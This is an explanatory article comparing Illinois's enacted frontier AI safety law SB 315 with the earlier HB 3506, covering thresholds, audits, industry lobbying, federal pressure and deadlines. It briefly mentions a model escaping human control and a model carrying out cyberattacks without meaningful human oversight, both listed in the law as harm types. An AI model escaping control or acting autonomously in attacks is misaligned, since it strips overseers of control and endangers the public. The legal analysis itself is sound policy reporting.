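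The law takes effect in two stages, so news reports also differ on when it starts. The whistleblower rules and a duty to file a disclosure statement with the state begin on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The act sets no later date for its transparency and incident reports, so those apparently begin in 2027 too.

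### HB 3506 and SB 315 compared

The table compares the version of HB 3506 that the House committee approved in March 2025 with the enacted text of SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | HB 3506 (2025, not enacted) | SB 315 (2026, enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that had trained a model with at least $5 million of computing power and used at least $100 million on models in the past 12 months | Developers of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
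| Harm threshold | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| Reporting | Public report at least every 90 days; no fixed deadline for incidents | Public report with each new or substantially modified model; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
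| Audits | Yearly; report published with redactions | Yearly from 2028; summary and redacted report published within 30 days |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

HB 3506 and SB 315 would cover mostly the same companies. A company that spent $100 million in a year on many mid-sized models would have fallen under HB 3506, but SB 315 doesn't cover it if no single model exceeds the threshold for operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. However, SB 315 has no 12-month window for training, so a rich company that stops training probably remains responsible for a dangerous older model. The law firm Akerman estimates that SB 315 covers perhaps a dozen companies.

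SB 315 has a lower casualty threshold than HB 3506 but covers fewer cyberattacks. An attack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". SB 315 therefore probably would not cover the risk of a criminal gang directing a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, which HB 3506 would have covered. However, SB 315 lists a model's escape from control as a separate type of harm, which Didech's March 2025 amendment had removed from HB 3506.

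Under SB 315, the public gets a report when a model is released, instead of one to four months later, but learns less about models that a company does not release. HB 3506 would have put assessments of unreleased models into public reports. SB 315 has large developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, normally every three months, and exempts those summaries from freedom of information requests. NPR Illinois reported that critics questioned these exemptions at a House hearing, and that supporters defended them as protection for cybersecurity and trade secrets.

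Under SB 315, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. HB 3506 had no such rule, but it would have let the Attorney General see unredacted documents on request. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that SB 315 gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted audit report.

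Unlike HB 3506, SB 315 gives no guidance for negligence suits. It creates no new right for private citizens to sue and leaves existing remedies unchanged.

### Didech's case for the law

Didech spoke about SB 315 far more than he is known to have spoken about HB 3506. On the House floor he described SB 315 as protection against "the most catastrophic risks" of advanced AI. The findings in HB 3506 had cited no incidents, but at the signing of SB 315 he argued that the harms were not theoretical because there had already been an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack using AI on a municipal water utility.

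His examples fit the law poorly. A shooting that a chatbot encouraged would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, because a person would have committed the crime and few shootings have more than 50 victims. The attack on the utility would count only if the model had acted without meaningful human oversight and could have done damage on the scale the law requires.

Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, offered better evidence. He testified that three leading companies had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help build a biological weapon, according to Schweikert's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). This is one of the dangers the law names, and the companies had little reason to exaggerate it unless they wanted to advertise their models' capabilities.

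"The states shouldn't be doing this," Didech said, in remarks that Akerman quotes. He would have preferred a federal law, but Congress had not acted and the technology was moving fast. He also thought that state laws made it "more likely for the federal government to pass something". After the signing, a statement from the Office of Speaker Emanuel “Chris” Welch, *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law*, quoted him as saying that companies had to prevent serious harm, "especially when it comes to protecting children". The act has no provisions specifically about children, though HB 4705 did.

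### Do the auditors exist?

Most industry opponents accepted the aims of SB 315 but objected to its audit requirement. In the Senate committee on May 13, Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. Senators then added rules on auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the protection of company secrets, and delayed the audits until 2028. Curran became a co-sponsor and called the bill "a bold first step", according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026), a republished Chicago Tribune report.

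The trade groups were not satisfied. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told the committee on May 20 that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Six days later NetChoice, a trade association for internet businesses, made the argument most fully in testimony to a House committee. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) wrote that the bill required audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but that nobody had developed such standards for the safety of advanced models and no body existed to license or certify the auditors. Bos argued that a company would therefore have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk a fine of up to $3 million.

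Some of NetChoice's testimony concerned provisions that the enacted law does not contain, including a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk. But its point about missing standards applies to the final text.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Pritzker to veto the bill on June 5. It argued in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) that audits could become "process for process's sake" without a trusted framework. It wanted Illinois to follow Virginia and Connecticut in first studying whether independent checks were feasible. Virginia's study is to examine whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether a state agency could license the firms that apply them.

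Didech replied that capable firms were already available. He said House legal staff and a working group of lawmakers had looked into the question and found a developing "ecosystem" of small specialist firms, along with international accounting firms that could do the work. The Secure AI Project also supported the requirement. Those responses covered who could carry out an audit, but not what standard the auditor would apply. Akerman, which generally expects the law to survive, calls the concern about auditing capacity "substantial".

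The missing standards matter more when a developer's framework is vague. Under SB 315, the auditor decides whether a developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own framework. If the framework requires a particular test before every release, the auditor can check the company's records without a general theory of safe AI. But if it only requires "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor has to make the kind of judgment that worried TechNet. Developers write the frameworks, so they can avoid much of the uncertainty by making specific commitments, though this also gives them a reason to commit only to what is easy to check.

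At the signing, Wisor acknowledged a related weakness: a company could follow its framework fully, have an auditor confirm it, and still release something dangerous. HB 3506 had the same limitation. As a next step, Wisor wanted outside experts to evaluate the risks directly.

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, had two further objections. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, said that audits were expensive for startups with few or no lawyers, and that Illinois was breaking with the common standard California and New York had set. "Everything else is defensible," he said in Reed's *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’* (2026).

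The cost argument is weak for now, since a company with less than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, doesn't need an audit. Kudon answered that $500 million would soon not be much money in AI. He also warned that small companies adapting other developers' models could count as frontier developers. There is some support for this in the text, which counts the computing power used for the original model as well as for later changes. But these small companies would have only the lighter duties, such as filing basic transparency reports and incident reports, and wouldn't need an audit.

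His complaint about uniformity is stronger. According to Dougherty, New York's law required only one independent audit, when a company first became large enough to qualify, but DLA Piper and other law firms describe Illinois as the only state with an audit requirement. Under either account, Illinois's yearly audit requirement was new.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the liability bill

The two best-known developers supported SB 315, including its audit provisions. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said that "enforceable accountability" mattered more as models grew more powerful. The company had also asked for some of the Senate amendments. Anthropic said the law turned practices that leading labs already followed voluntarily into a baseline for everyone, which suggests that it expected modest extra costs and would welcome competitors having to bear them too.

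OpenAI presented its support as a route to national rules. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its global affairs team, told a Senate committee that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction" by passing aligned laws. The company later called this approach "reverse federalism". On the day of the House vote, OpenAI released a voluntary governance framework designed to match the three states' requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

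Earlier in the year, OpenAI had reportedly backed a very different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed on February 4. Under that bill, a developer would not have been liable for critical harms caused by its model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer could instead comply by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

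HB 3506 would have made a good protocol a relevant consideration in a negligence suit, whereas publishing one under SB 3444 would have removed liability for negligence. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, the day after it passed SB 315.

Other large technology companies may have been less enthusiastic. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, sent lawmakers a letter on the morning of the House vote asking them to reject SB 315, according to Akerman, though the group's position may not reflect what each partner wanted.

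### Why this bill passed easily

The idea succeeded in 2026 partly because California and New York had already passed similar laws. When HB 3506 stalled in April 2025, no state had a law of this kind. A year later, Illinois lawmakers could copy definitions and duties from laws that the largest developers already had to follow, and could present the bill as a step towards a national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* also credits a sudden "change of heart" by a key voice in the debate, probably OpenAI.

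SB 315 also had broader political support than HB 3506, which had one sponsor in 2025 and no Republican votes in committee. The Senate's Republican leader co-sponsored SB 315, a working group of House Democrats backed it, and the governor announced on the evening of the House vote that he would sign it. Its sponsors also settled some objections before the floor votes, whereas Didech's last rewrite of HB 3506 never came to a vote.

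Akerman attributes part of the law's success to its modesty, since it requires disclosure and audits but doesn't dictate what models may do. This explains less than the other reasons, because HB 3506 was modest in much the same way. The audits can't have made the bill impossible to pass in 2025 either, since the House approved a yearly audit in 2026 without a single opposing vote. The difference in 2026 was that two of the companies facing the audits were in favor, though the trade groups were still opposed.

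### Federal pressure and the first deadline

Illinois acted against the wishes of the Trump administration. President Trump had warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI (Levy, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026), and his executive order that month directed federal agencies to work towards overriding state laws. The Justice Department has a task force looking for cases to join. The department had already joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado repealed that law before it took effect.

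Akerman expects any challenge to SB 315 to rely on one of three arguments, and thinks the law would probably survive them all:

- **Compelled speech.** A developer could object that the state forces it to speak. But the law asks for facts about safety procedures, which courts treat more leniently than a demand to take sides on a disputed question.
- **Vagueness.** Terms such as "expert-level assistance" and "meaningful human oversight" have no definition. Courts usually tolerate more of this in civil regulation than in criminal law.
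- **Interstate commerce.** Developers can't easily run separate safety programs for each state, so Illinois is in effect setting rules for the country. The law doesn't favor Illinois businesses, however, and the Supreme Court has urged caution before striking down state laws that don't discriminate.

When the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reviewed the act after its signing in July, there had been no federal challenge to the California or New York laws. The firm thought the Illinois law might be more exposed to one because of its audit provisions.

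Congress could also replace the state rules. SB 315 partly allows for this. If the state's emergency management agency designates a federal standard as equivalent, a developer can follow that standard instead. To qualify, the federal standard would have to require independent audits too. DLA Piper reported in July that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license the organizations that audit large developers. Licensing would provide much of what NetChoice and CCIA said was missing.

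The first deadline, January 1, 2027, will probably arrive before any of this is resolved. From then on, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file that lists its owners, offices and contacts. It must also pay a share of the cost of running the program. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The audits follow a year later, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before the first required one is due.
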